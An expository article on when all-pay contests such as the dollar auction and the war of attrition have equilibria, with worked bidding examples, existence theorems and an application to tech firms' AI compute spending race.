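# Equilibrium existence in all-pay contests and AI compute spending races

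## Contests in which the losers pay too

An all-pay contest is a competition for a prize in which the losers do not get back the money, effort or time they spent. In an ordinary auction, only the winner pays. Two companies lobbying for the same government licence are in an all-pay contest, as are two laboratories chasing the same patent. Krishna and Morgan (1997), in *An Analysis of the War of Attrition and the All-Pay Auction*, mention arms races, lobbying, fights between animals and firms' struggles to outlast one another as situations that researchers have modelled this way.

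Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, treats such a contest as a game and looks for its equilibria. An equilibrium is, roughly, a combination of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only their own. Many games are known to have one. Existence is less certain for all-pay contests, because the standard proofs rely on a limit to what each participant may spend, and the rules often set no limit.

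### The dollar auction

The best-known all-pay contest is a party game that the economist Martin Shubik proposed in *The Dollar Auction game* (1971). An auctioneer sells a one-dollar bill by open, rising bids. The highest bidder gets the dollar, but the two highest bidders both pay what they bid. In Shubik's own example, quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist (2011), if the bidding stops with one person at 10 cents and another at 25, the higher bidder gets the dollar and the other loses 10 cents.

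Suppose Ann and Beth bid in steps of five cents. Ann opens with 5, Beth answers with 10, Ann goes to 15, and so on. At each turn the bidder who is behind compares what she loses by quitting with what she ends up with if she raises and her rival then quits. These are some of the turns on the way up, in cents:

| Whose turn | Her bid so far | Rival's bid | If she quits | If she raises and the rival quits |
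|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beth | 0 | 5 | 0 | +90 (bids 10) |
| Ann | 5 | 10 | −5 | +85 (bids 15) |
| Ann | 45 | 50 | −45 | +45 (bids 55) |
| Beth | 50 | 55 | −50 | +40 (bids 60) |
| Beth | 90 | 95 | −90 | 0 (bids 100) |
| Ann | 95 | 100 | −95 | −5 (bids 105) |
| Beth | 100 | 105 | −100 | −10 (bids 110) |

Raising comes out 90 cents ahead of quitting in every row, even the last, where Beth bids 110 and both bids have passed a dollar. The level of the bidding doesn't affect the comparison, because a bidder loses the money she has already offered whether she raises or quits. Once Ann reaches 55, the auctioneer is making a profit, because the two bids together exceed a dollar. Once Beth reaches 100, neither woman can come out ahead, and they keep bidding only to lose less.

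The last column assumes that Beth gives up, but she has the same table in front of her. For Ann, a raise costs another 10 cents and buys only a chance of the dollar. If she plans to raise once more and then stop, she can expect to gain only if she thinks the chance that Beth will quit is above one in ten. Her decision therefore depends on what she thinks Beth will do, and Beth has to make the same kind of guess about her.

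Shubik reported that total payments of three to five dollars for the one-dollar bill were not uncommon. His evidence came from parties rather than controlled experiments, and he recommended playing with a large crowd in high spirits, at an hour when people were not yet inclined to calculate. Researchers have since run the game in the laboratory with few changes. In *People escalate against a competitor labelled human* (2026), two players bid for 100 points in steps of 5, with no cap, and both pay their bids. A player who wins with a bid of 60 gains 40 points, while one who loses with a bid of 55 is down 55 points.

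### Who pays what

The dollar auction belongs to a family of contests that differ in how they pick the winner and in what the winner pays. The table lists the four most relevant here, and its last column shows what happens when one bidder offers 60 cents and the other 55.

| Contest | Who wins | Winner pays | Losers pay | Bids of 60 and 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price all-pay auction | Highest sealed bid | Own bid | Own bid | 60 and 55 |
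| Second-price all-pay auction | Highest sealed bid | The loser's bid | Own bid | 55 and 55 |
| Dollar auction | Highest open bid | Own bid | Second-highest bidder pays own bid, others nothing | 60 and 55 |
| Lottery contest | A random draw; chance of winning equals share of total spending | Own bid | Own bid | 60 and 55, with chances of about 52% and 48% |

The second-price all-pay auction is also called the war of attrition, which helps explain its odd payment rule. Suppose two animals compete for food, each with a private limit on how long it will stay. The contest ends when the less patient one leaves. Both have then spent time equal to the loser's limit, even though the winner was willing to stay longer. With more than two bidders, the winner pays the highest losing bid and every loser pays their own bid (*The Targeted-Loss Exposure Frontier in Auctions*, 2026).

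The rule for the winner's payment changes what a very high bid costs. A bidder who offers five dollars for the one-dollar bill pays five dollars in the first-price auction, but nothing in the second-price auction if the rival stays out.

Two bidders in a dollar auction pay as they would in a first-price all-pay auction, but they bid in the open and can change their minds. Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, emphasize this difference. A bidder may plan to drop out at 50 cents, but when the price gets there, the 50 cents are already lost and one more small raise would regain the lead, so the plan looks less wise. Ødegaard and Zheng also use a version in which every bidder pays, including the third and fourth, because none of the losers in an arms race or a research race recover their spending. With two bidders, the versions are the same.

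In the lottery contest, a bidder can improve the odds by spending more but cannot guarantee a win, which is closer to how lobbying or research usually works. The contest success function is the formula that converts everyone's spending into chances of winning. In the lottery contest, a player's chance is their own spending divided by the total. In the two sealed-bid auctions, the highest bidder's chance is 1 and everyone else's is 0, and bidders tied for highest have equal chances.

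### Strategies, replies and equilibria

A player's strategy set contains all the choices available to that player. If Ann enters a first-price all-pay auction for a dollar and can bid 0, 5, 10 cents and so on without limit, her strategy set is unbounded. If a rule forbids bids above two dollars, or if she has only two dollars to spend, the set is bounded at two dollars. Strategies are longer when bidding is open, as in the dollar auction, because each one must specify what Ann would do at every pair of bids that could arise.

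A best reply is a choice that does at least as well as any other, given what the rivals do. If Beth's sealed bid is 30 cents, Ann's best reply is 35 cents, which wins the dollar and leaves her 65 cents better off. If Beth bids 100 cents, Ann's best reply is to bid nothing, since winning would cost her 105 cents.

Those are replies to a pure strategy, which is one definite choice. A player who uses a mixed strategy draws her choice at random from a distribution she picked in advance. Suppose Beth tosses a coin and bids 0 on heads and 50 on tails. Ann can bid 5 and win half the time, for an average gain of 50 − 5 = 45 cents, or bid 55 and win every time, for a gain of 100 − 55 = 45 cents. No other bid does as well, so both are best replies, and so is any random mixture of the two.

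A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, each a best reply to the others. Suppose Ann bids 100 and Beth bids 0 in a second-price all-pay auction for a prize of 100. Ann wins and pays Beth's bid of 0, so she cannot do better. Beth could win only by bidding more than 100, but she would then pay Ann's bid of 100 and gain nothing, so her bid of 0 is also a best reply.

Open bidding calls for a stricter notion of equilibrium than Nash's, because a Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that a bidder would not carry out. The textbook *Game Theory Through Examples* has a form of Shubik's auction in which Ann and Beth take turns, bids rise by 10 units and the number of rounds is limited. Suppose that only two bids are possible, and that the item is worth 100 to Ann but only 15 to Beth. Ann can bid 10 or pass, and Beth can then take the item for 10 if Ann passed or for 20 if Ann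 bid. Suppose also that Beth plans to top any bid, so Ann passes. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither gains by changing her own plan alone. A bid would cost Ann 10 and win her nothing, and Beth is paying 10 for an item worth 15 to her. But if Ann did bid, Beth would rather pass than pay 20 for that item.

Subgame perfect equilibrium rules such threats out. It requires strategies that form an equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points that actual play never reaches. In the example, the only subgame perfect equilibrium is for Ann to bid 10 and for Beth to pass if Ann bids and take the item for 10 if Ann passes. The same test matters for the dollar auction, where a bidder may vow to keep raising whatever the loss. O'Neill (1986), in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, and Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky (2006), in *Jump Bidding and Budget Constraints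 in All-Pay Auctions and Wars of Attrition*, showed that the result there depends on budgets and on how much a bidder may raise the bid at once.

### Four outcomes that people confuse

People tend to say that an out-of-control bidding war "has no equilibrium". This can mean at least four things, which call for different remedies.

A game may have no equilibrium, even when the players can randomise. Suppose Ann and Beth each name a whole number, the higher number wins a dollar, and neither player pays anything. Whatever number Ann names, Beth can name a higher one. Randomising does not help, because whatever distribution Beth uses, Ann can bring her chance of winning as close to certainty as she likes by naming a large enough number. The same is true for Beth, so in an equilibrium both players would have to win almost every time, which is impossible. The game has no equilibrium because the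 numbers have no upper limit. If the rules allow only numbers up to 1,000, both players name 1,000, split the dollar on average, and have no reason to change.

Other games, such as the first-price all-pay auction, lack an equilibrium only when players must make definite choices. If the two bids differ, the loser should have bid nothing. But against a bid of nothing, the winner should have bid only 5 cents, and against a bid of 5 cents, the loser would do better with 10. If the bids are equal, either player gains by adding 5 cents and taking the whole prize. So no pair of definite bids is stable, but the auction does have an equilibrium in which both players randomise. This distinction matters for predicting spending. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models AI developers who invest to climb public rankings. It concentrates on pure strategies, in which players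 make definite choices, because these correspond to stable investment plans. It finds that a pure-strategy equilibrium need not exist unless the returns to investment diminish fast enough.

Too many equilibria can be as troublesome as too few. The second-price auction above has one equilibrium in which Ann bids 100 and Beth stays out, and another in which Beth bids 100 and Ann stays out. Theory gives no reason to expect one rather than the other, and if each woman expects the other to give way, both bid 100 and each pays 100 cents for an even chance of the dollar. Ødegaard and Zheng found a continuum of equilibria in the dollar auction and suggested that the escalation seen in classrooms may be a failure to coordinate on one of them, whereas O'Neill had blamed the bidders' irrationality.

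Finally, a game may have a single equilibrium in definite choices that leaves every player worse off than another outcome would. Ann and Beth, for example, can each spend either 0 or 40 cents to compete for a dollar. The higher spender wins, and a tie gives each an even chance. If both spend nothing, each expects 50 cents. But each does better by spending 40, whatever the other does. Against a rival who spends nothing, it brings 60 cents instead of 50, and against one who spends 40, it brings an expected 10 instead of 0. Both therefore spend 40 and expect 10.

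Even so, each expects to gain something. When a player can stay out at no cost, no equilibrium leaves that player with an expected loss, though an unlucky bidder may well lose money in a particular contest. Players can expect to lose only if the contest also harms those who stay out. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports on a model with this feature, in which Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn study a race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work). In their model, firms sometimes keep racing even when the expected value of success is negative, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part.

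Economists have recently begun to apply contest theory to technology companies' spending on computing power for AI. According to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*, the first four of those companies were on track in November 2026 to spend more than $720 billion that year on data centres and other capital projects, roughly three times as much as two years before. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* calculated that all five spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment in their latest quarter than their operations brought in. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, treats the boom as a contest for a few dominant positions. As in an all-pay contest, the losers would forfeit much of their spending, because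 their specialised hardware would sell at a heavy loss in a bust. In the paper's model, investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level. The bank's annual report, as Fortune (2026) describes it, warns that competitive pressure to invest lowers the sector's total gain after costs and could turn it negative. The comparison with an all-pay contest is imperfect, because a company that falls behind still owns data centres and may find tenants for them.

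## What guarantees an equilibrium, and what can go wrong

John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies. A game is finite if it has finitely many players and each has finitely many pure strategies. For example, Ann and Beth might compete for a dollar in a first-price all-pay auction where bids must be multiples of 5 cents from 0 to 200. Each has 41 possible bids, so the auction has an equilibrium.

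Finiteness helps the proof in two ways. First, a player with 41 options always has a best one, because any 41 payoffs include a largest. Second, a mixed strategy is a list of 41 probabilities that add up to 1, so each probability stays between 0 and 1, and expected payoffs change gradually as the probabilities change. A fixed-point theorem then shows that the game has an equilibrium, a combination of mixed strategies in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'.

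Economists usually treat spending as continuous, which gives each player infinitely many choices. Irving Glicksberg proved the standard result for that case in 1952, as Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026) recount in *All Games Have Equilibria*. He showed that a mixed equilibrium exists if every player's strategy set is compact and all payoffs are continuous. A set of spending levels is compact if it is bounded and includes its end points. Payoffs are continuous if a small change in anyone's spending changes every payoff only slightly.

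A single player who wants the largest number available illustrates why the conditions are needed. If the player can choose any whole number, no choice is best because there is no upper limit. If the player can choose any number below 1, no choice is best because there is always a larger number that is still below 1. If the player can choose any number from 0 to 1 inclusive but gets nothing for choosing exactly 1, the set is compact, but there is still no best choice because the payoff drops suddenly at 1.

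Guaranteeing an equilibrium in definite choices requires stronger conditions. *Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games* (Nessah and Tian, 2014) states Gérard Debreu's 1952 theorem, which requires continuous payoffs, compact strategy sets without gaps, and quasiconcavity. Quasiconcavity means, roughly, that as a player spends more, the player's payoff may rise and then fall but may not fall and then rise again. All-pay auctions violate this condition. If Beth bids 30 for a prize of 100, Ann's payoff falls from 0 to almost −30 as her bid rises towards 30, jumps to almost 70 just above 30, and then falls again.

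### Jumps at ties

That leap also violates continuity. These are the payoffs, in cents, when Beth bids 30 and a tie gives each woman an even chance:

| Ann's bid | Ann's payoff | Beth's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | −29 | 70 | 41 |
| 30 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 31 | 69 | −30 | 39 |

If Ann can bid any fraction of a cent, she has no best reply to a bid of 30 cents. A bid of 30.1 cents wins, but 30.01 also wins and costs less, and so on. Glicksberg's theorem therefore doesn't cover the auction, even with a two-dollar limit on bids.

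Jumps like this can leave a game with no equilibrium. Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published an example in 1957, which Khan and colleagues present as a battle. Two commanders each divide one unit of force between two battlefields, and the larger force wins each field. One commander also has an extra half-unit stationed on the second field. The strategy sets are compact, but the game has no equilibrium in ordinary mixed strategies, not even an approximate one. A commander who is tied on one field can add force there only by taking it from the other field, and may have none left to take. A bidder in an all-pay auction can usually break a tie by bidding slightly more, so ties are much less likely to prevent an equilibrium there.

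In 1986, Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin gave the first widely useful existence theorem for games whose payoffs jump. *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games* (Reny, 2020) explains that they approximated the game with finite ones. For example, Ann and Beth might bid in steps of 5 cents, then 1 cent, then a tenth of a cent. Each version has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem. Because the bids stay within a fixed range, some sequence of these equilibria converges to a limiting pair of bid distributions. But the limit may not be an equilibrium of the game with continuous bids. If Ann bids one step more than Beth in every approximation, she always wins, but as the steps shrink to zero, the limit becomes a tie.

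Dasgupta and Maskin imposed three conditions to prevent such accidents:

- Payoffs jump only along a few lines, such as the line of equal bids.
- The players' total payoff is never suddenly lower at a point than right beside it.
- A player who replaces a bid with a random one very close to it loses almost nothing.

The tie in the table passes. A small change in the bids hardly changes the total payoff, because the prize only goes from one player to the other. If Ann blurs her bid by randomizing slightly around 30, she wins about half the time, for a payoff close to 70, and loses about half the time, for a payoff close to −30. This averages to about the 20 she gets from the tie.

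Suppose instead that the prize is worth 100 to Ann and 60 to Beth. If both bid close to 30 and Ann is just ahead, their payoffs total about 100 − 60 = 40. If they tie at 30, each has half a chance of winning, and the total drops to 50 + 30 − 60 = 20. This drop violates the condition on totals, even though the auction is an ordinary one.

Reny (1999), in *On the Existence of Pure and Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibria*, used a more flexible requirement called better-reply security. It concerns what players earn as their choices approach a combination that is not an equilibrium. Where payoffs jump, the limit of these earnings depends on the direction of approach. For every such combination and every possible limit, some player must have a choice that earns them strictly more than they get in that limit, even if their rivals change their choices slightly.

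In the example with unequal values, suppose both bids approach 30 with Ann ahead, so that Ann's payoff approaches 70 and Beth's approaches −30. Beth can bid 31 instead, which earns her 29 even if Ann raises her bid to 30.5. The player with a secure improvement need not always be the same. If Beth is ahead, Ann has one, and at an exact tie both players do.

Better-reply security guarantees an equilibrium in pure strategies if the strategy sets are compact and convex and the payoffs are quasiconcave. Payoffs in an all-pay auction aren't quasiconcave, so one applies the theorem to mixed strategies, treating each distribution over bids as a single choice. Expected payoffs are then automatically quasiconcave, but better-reply security is harder to check for distributions than for individual bids.

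In 1990, Leo Simon and William Zame instead left open how the prize is divided at a tie, specifying only which divisions were possible. They proved that, on compact sets, at least one tie-breaking rule within that range gives the game a mixed equilibrium. Leaving the rule open is reasonable when nothing in the situation determines how a tie is divided. Reny gives the example of two firms charging the same price, whose customers have no particular reason to split evenly between them. Khan and colleagues object that in an auction the tie-breaking rule is part of the game, so changing it means analysing a different game.

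This objection matters little for all-pay auctions. Haimanko (2023), in *Bayesian Nash equilibrium in all-pay auctions with interdependent types*, proved that the auction has the same equilibria under every tie-breaking rule. Ties for the highest bid have probability zero in equilibrium, and a bidder who could gain by moving to a bid that might tie could gain almost as much by bidding slightly more. Haimanko starts from an artificial rule that awards every tie to the bidder who values the prize most, which stops the total payoff from dropping, and then shows that the choice of rule makes no difference. The result covers bidders with private information and unequal values. It assumes a maximum bid so high that bidding nothing is better. Otherwise, bidders could tie at the maximum and have no room to bid more.

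All these theorems require compact strategy sets. A short proof in Reny's survey, for a condition somewhat weaker than better-reply security, shows why. Suppose a game satisfies this condition but has no equilibrium. Then every combination of mixed strategies has a neighbourhood and a finite list of alternative strategies such that, at any combination in the neighbourhood, some player gains by switching to a strategy on the list. By compactness, finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover all the combinations, so merging their lists gives one finite list that works for the whole game.

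If the players can choose only from that list, the game is finite, so by Nash's theorem it has an equilibrium, where nobody gains by switching to anything else on the list. But at every combination, somebody can gain by switching to something on the list. This contradiction means that the original game has an equilibrium. If the strategy sets were not compact, it might take infinitely many neighbourhoods to cover the game, and the proof would then have no finite list to use.

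### Spending without an upper limit

The standard example of a game with no equilibrium is the larger-number game of the previous section, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. It doesn't even have an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player could gain more than a little by changing strategy. Whatever distributions Ann and Beth use, one of them, say Ann, wins no more than half the time. By naming a large enough number, she could win more than 99% of the time, a gain of more than 49 percentage points.

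With a cap, both players name the largest permitted number, but these equilibria do not converge as the cap rises. Once the cap has passed any given number, such as ten million, the probability that Ann names that number or a smaller one is zero. In the limit every whole number has probability zero, but the probabilities must add up to 1, so the limit is not a probability distribution. The probability has escaped to infinity, which cannot happen on a compact set.

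One response is to accept such distributions. Khan and colleagues use finitely additive probabilities, which can give each whole number a probability of 0 and the set of all whole numbers a probability of 1. They prove that every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium in such strategies. In Wald's game, the equilibria that arise as limits of finite versions either give the players equal payoffs or let one of them always win. They interpret equal payoffs as meaning that the players are equally good at naming large numbers, and a constant winner as meaning that one player is better at it.

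This is not much help as a forecast of spending, and it is hard to see how anyone would draw an actual number from such a distribution. The theorem also requires bounded payoffs, but a contest with unlimited spending has unlimited possible losses.

Fortnow and Santhanam (2009), in *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, instead penalize the time it takes to work out and write down an enormous number. In their model, a payoff of v shrinks to v(1 − δ)^t after t steps of computation, where δ is a small constant. The game then has an equilibrium, of a kind they define for such models, in which both players spend so long on their numbers that their payoffs dwindle to zero. Wald's original game has no penalty for naming a bigger number. In an all-pay contest, spending is costly by definition, and that is often enough to make the theorems for compact sets apply.

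### The truncation argument

Suppose the rules allow any amount of spending. Write u(x, y) for a player's payoff from spending x while the rivals spend y.

1. Find a level T above which spending is always worse than staying out, so that u(x, y) < u(0, y) for every x above T and every possible y. T may differ between players.
2. Delete all spending above T. What remains is the range from 0 to T, which is compact.
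3. Apply a theorem for compact sets to the trimmed game. Glicksberg's will do if payoffs are continuous. If they jump at ties, one of the theorems for discontinuous games is needed. Let U be the player's expected payoff in the resulting equilibrium.
4. Put the deleted choices back and check that they tempt nobody. Spending more than T is worse than spending nothing against every y, so it is also worse on average against the rivals' equilibrium strategies. Spending nothing was available in the trimmed game, where it earned at most U. Spending more than T therefore earns less than U, and the player stays put.

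The equilibrium of the truncated game is thus an equilibrium of the original. Truncation also loses no equilibria, because a player who spent more than T with some probability could do better by spending nothing on those occasions.

If a prize is worth 100 plus half of what the winner spends, a player who spends x and is certain to win gains 100 + x/2 − x. This is negative once x passes 200, so T is 200. For a fixed prize, T is the player's reach, the highest spending at which a certain win is no worse than staying out. If the prize grew by as much as the winner spent, a certain win would bring a net gain of 100 at any level of spending, and step 1 would fail.

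In *Asymmetric all-pay auctions with spillovers*, Betto and Thomas (2024) study a two-player auction where either player's bid can affect the value of the prize. Bids can be any amount from zero up, but Betto and Thomas assume that any high enough bid costs a player more than the prize could be worth to them, whatever the rival bids. Each player therefore has a level they will never reach, so bids can be confined to a bounded range. Under some further conditions on costs and values, they prove that the auction has exactly one equilibrium.

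A careless truncation fails at step 4. If Wald's game is capped at 1,000, both players name 1,000, but once 1,001 is allowed again, either can win outright by naming it. The capped game had an equilibrium only because the cap removed the larger numbers that players would switch to, even though no large number in Wald's game is worse than naming zero.

The condition in Step 1 is stronger than existence requires. Each deleted choice only needs to do no better than some retained choice against rivals who stay within their own limits. The equilibrium of the restricted game is then also an equilibrium of the full game, although the full game may have others with higher spending.

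### Existence without compactness

Some theorems drop more of the standard assumptions. Baye, Tian and Zhou (1993), in *Characterizations of the Existence of Equilibria in Games*, dispensed with both continuity and quasiconcavity. Their method reduces the search for an equilibrium to a question about one function. Let x be the players' current choices and y a list of proposed switches, one for each player. Work out what each player would earn by switching alone, and add up the results:

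U(y, x) = the sum over all players i of uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ),

where x₋ᵢ stands for the current choices of everyone except i. The choices x are an equilibrium exactly when no y makes U(y, x) greater than U(x, x). If some player could gain, y could change that player's choice alone and the sum would rise.

Diagonal transfer continuity and diagonal transfer quasiconcavity replace the usual conditions. The first requires that whenever x is not an equilibrium, a single y raises the sum at x and at everything close to it. The second requires, roughly, that no finite list of proposed switches can together upset every combination of choices. Baye and colleagues showed that an equilibrium in definite choices cannot exist without this second condition. As Reny states them, these results still require compact strategy sets, so they don't by themselves settle whether an equilibrium exists in contests with unlimited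 spending.

Tian (2015), in *On the existence of equilibria in games with arbitrary strategy spaces*, went further and gave a single condition that is both necessary and sufficient for an equilibrium in which no player randomizes. The condition concerns chains of proposals in which a second upsets the first and a third upsets the second. The strategy sets can take almost any form, but according to Khan and colleagues, when they are not compact, the theorem requires the condition to hold on some compact part of the strategy set.

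They place it among results that use boundary conditions, which are assumptions about the payoffs from extreme choices that push best replies back towards moderate ones. Truncation is the bluntest of these because it makes every extreme choice worse than zero. More general conditions are harder to use. Reny notes that diagonal transfer quasiconcavity, for example, is often difficult to check in practice. A condition that holds exactly when an equilibrium exists can be as hard to verify as existence itself.

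### When the conditions fail

Most of these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a contest that violates them may still have an equilibrium. In a simple example from Nessah and Tian, two players each choose a number from 0 to 1. A player's payoff is their own number, plus 1 if the other's number is above one half and minus 1 if it isn't. Each player does best by choosing 1 whatever the other does, so the equilibrium is for both to choose 1.

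Yet the game fails better-reply security at the point where both players choose one half, which is not an equilibrium. As their choices approach that point from above, each player's payoff approaches 1.5. Neither can secure more than that, because the other might choose one half or less, and then even choosing 1 earns nothing.

Unbounded strategy sets don't rule out an equilibrium either. If Wald's game is reversed so that the smaller number wins, both players name zero in equilibrium, although they could still name any number. In the second-price all-pay auction, even an enormous bid costs nothing if the rival stays out, so no level T satisfies step 1 of the truncation argument, but the auction still has more than one equilibrium.

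Proving that a contest has no equilibrium requires showing that under every combination of strategies, including mixed ones, at least one player could gain by changing their own strategy. The 99% argument shows this for Wald's game. Showing that spending has no ceiling, or that payoffs jump at ties, proves only that a particular theorem does not apply.

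## Sealed bids for a fixed prize

When the prize has a fixed value, both the first-price and second-price sealed-bid all-pay auctions have an equilibrium, even with no cap on bids. Nobody bids more than the prize is worth to them in the first-price auction, but in the second-price auction bidders sometimes bid several times that value, and there is some chance that they will exceed any given amount. Except in cases with private information, bidders in this section know what the prize is worth to each other.

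### The first-price auction

If Ann and Beth both value the prize at v, any bid above v is certain to lose money. The truncation argument therefore works with T = v, and the auction has an equilibrium.

Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) worked out all the equilibria in *The all-pay auction with complete information*. No pair of fixed bids is stable, so both bidders must randomise, and neither can make any single bid above zero with positive probability. If Beth bid exactly 30 a tenth of the time, Ann would never bid just under 30, since a tiny increase would win her many more auctions. Beth could then lower her bid of 30 without winning any less often. Similarly, the range of bids has no gaps. If neither bidder ever bid between 20 and 40, a bid of 40 would win no more often than a bid just above 20.

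The bids therefore spread over a continuous range, which starts at zero. A bidder at the bottom of the range almost always loses and pays almost nothing, so she earns about zero. All the bids that a player uses must earn the same on average, or she would drop the worse ones, so every bid in the range earns zero. Let F(x) be the chance that Beth bids x or less. Ann's bid of x costs her x and wins with probability F(x), which gives

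vF(x) − x = 0, or F(x) = x/v.

F rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = v, so every bid between 0 and v is equally likely. With a prize of 100, a bid of 30 wins 30% of the time and a bid of 80 wins 80% of the time, and both break even on average. A bid of 120 always wins the prize but costs 20 more than it is worth. Ann can't average more than zero, so drawing her bid from the same distribution is a best reply.

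Each woman bids 50 on average, so their expected total spending is 100, the value of the prize. The total in any one auction can be anything up to 200, and it exceeds 100 half the time.

With two equal bidders, this is the only equilibrium. With three or more, there are infinitely many. In the symmetric equilibrium for three bidders, F(x) is the square root of x/v. In another, with a prize of 100, the third bidder, Carol, bids zero half the time and otherwise bids above 25. Below 25, Ann and Beth tend to bid higher than they would in the symmetric equilibrium, so Carol would lose money on average by making a small bid. If she bid 12.5, she would beat both rivals only one time in sixteen and lose 6.25 on average. Baye and colleagues proved that in all these equilibria, every bidder has an expected payoff of zero and total bids average v. A forecaster who knew only the value of the prize could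 therefore predict average total spending but not each bidder's share of it.

### Bidders with unequal values

Suppose the prize is worth 100 to Ann and 60 to Beth. Beth never bids above 60, so Ann can secure almost 40 by bidding slightly more than that. In equilibrium she earns exactly 40 on average and Beth earns zero. Writing v₁ for the higher value and v₂ for the lower, the distributions for bids from 0 to v₂ are:

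- Ann: F₁(x) = x/v₂
- Beth: F₂(x) = (v₁ − v₂ + x)/v₁

Ann spreads her bids evenly between 0 and 60. Beth stays out 40% of the time and otherwise does the same. A bid of x by Ann wins with probability (40 + x)/100, so it brings her 40 + x on average and costs x. A bid of x by Beth wins with probability x/60, so it brings her x on average, the same as it costs.

Ann spends 30 on average and Beth 18, and Ann wins 70% of the time. Their average total of 48 is less than the prize is worth to either of them, because Ann's advantage discourages Beth from competing. Differences in value can also represent differences in ability. For example, a lobbyist who gets the same influence for half the money behaves like one who values the prize twice as much.

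If there are more than two bidders and all their values differ, only the two with the highest values bid, and the equilibrium is unique. When one strong bidder faces several equally weak challengers, there are again infinitely many equilibria, but average total spending now depends on which one they play. In an example from Baye and colleagues, scaled up to values of 200, 100 and 100, the bidders spend a total of 75 on average if one challenger stays out and about 72.4 if both challengers use the same strategy.

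### When only the top two pay

The dollar auction's payment rule, under which only the two highest bidders pay, can also be used with sealed bids. Suppose Ann, Beth and Carol each value a prize at v.

A bid above v loses money if it comes first or second and breaks even if it comes third. Step 1 of the truncation argument requires such a bid to be strictly worse than a bid of zero in every case, which is not true when it comes third. But it never does better than a bid of zero, so an equilibrium of the game with bids limited to v remains an equilibrium without the limit.

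To find a symmetric equilibrium, suppose each rival bids x or less with probability F. Ann's bid of x comes first with probability F², when both rivals are below her, and second with probability 2F(1 − F), when exactly one is. Her expected payoff is

F²v − x[F² + 2F(1 − F)] = F²(v + x) − 2xF.

As in the first-price auction, a bid near zero earns about zero, so every bid in use must earn zero. Setting the payoff to zero and dividing by F gives

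F(x) = 2x/(v + x), for x from 0 to v.

This is 0 at x = 0 and 2v/2v = 1 at x = v, and it rises throughout, so it is a proper distribution. For a prize of 100, it gives Ann the following prospects:

| Ann's bid | Comes first | Comes second | Comes third | Average winnings | Average payment | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 16% | 48% | 36% | 16 | 16 | 0 |
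| 60 | 56.25% | 37.5% | 6.25% | 56.25 | 56.25 | 0 |
| 100 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 110 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100 | 110 | −10 |

No bid earns more than zero on average, so the strategies form an equilibrium. Bidders bid more when the lowest bidder doesn't have to pay. The average bid is about 38.6, compared with 33.3 in the symmetric equilibrium where all three pay. But total payments average 100 under both rules, because the prize is always awarded and each bidder's expected profit is zero.

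There is also an equilibrium in which Carol bids nothing and the other two bid uniformly between 0 and 100, as they would without her. If she bid 50, she would win a quarter of the time, for average winnings of 25, but she would pay 50 whether or not she won.

### The second-price auction

In the second-price all-pay auction, the winner pays the loser's bid, so the argument against bidding more than v no longer holds. For example, a bidder competing with Beth for a prize worth 100 could bid 100 or 150. If Beth bids less than 100, both bids win and cost the same. If Beth bids 120, bidding 100 means losing the auction and paying 100, while bidding 150 means winning the prize and paying 120, for a net loss of only 20. The higher bid does worse only if Beth bids more than 150, so neither bid is always better.

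In the auction's pure equilibria, one bidder stays out and the other bids at least as much as the prize is worth to her rival. The winner need not be the bidder who values the prize more. If the prize is worth 100 to Ann and 60 to Beth, there is an equilibrium in which Beth bids 100 and Ann stays out. Levin (2004) points out in *Wars of Attrition* that the bidders waste nothing on fighting in such equilibria.

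A symmetric equilibrium also exists. John Maynard Smith, who introduced the war of attrition in 1974 as a model of animal conflict, found it for two contestants who value the prize equally, as Nalebuff and Riley (1985) recount. It is easiest to derive by thinking of a bid as a plan to stay in until spending reaches that level. Suppose both women are still in at x. Staying for a further small amount dx costs Ann dx and wins her v if Beth leaves in that interval. Ann is indifferent between leaving and staying if the chance of Beth leaving is dx/v. Beth must therefore leave at a constant rate of 1/v, which gives

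F(x) = 1 − exp(−x/v).

The result is easy to check. If Ann bids x, the cases in which she wins add x·exp(−x/v) to her expected payoff, after subtracting Beth's bids. She loses with probability exp(−x/v) and then pays x, which subtracts the same amount. Every bid from zero upwards therefore has an expected payoff of zero, so Ann cannot gain by deviating.

Each woman bids more than v with probability exp(−1), or about 37%, and more than five times v with probability about 0.7%. The bids have no upper limit, and the equilibrium would fail if there were one. Levin explains that if Beth were certain to leave by some level T, she would lose every contest that got that far and would have done better to leave at the start. Larger bids become unlikely so quickly that the probabilities still add up to 1 and the average bid is only v, unlike in Wald's larger-number game, where all the probability escapes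 to infinity.

The next table compares this equilibrium with that of the first-price auction when Ann and Beth both value the prize at 100, and when Ann values it at 100 and Beth at 60.

| | First-price | Second-price, both randomise |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal values** | | |
| Average total spending | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that the total exceeds 100 | 50% | 37% |
| Chance that the total exceeds 200 | 0% | 14% |
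| Chance that the total exceeds 400 | 0% | 2% |
| **Unequal values** | | |
| Average total spending | 48 | 75 |
| Ann's chance of winning | 70% | 37.5% |
| Ann's average payoff | 40 | 0 |
| Beth's average payoff | 0 | 0 |

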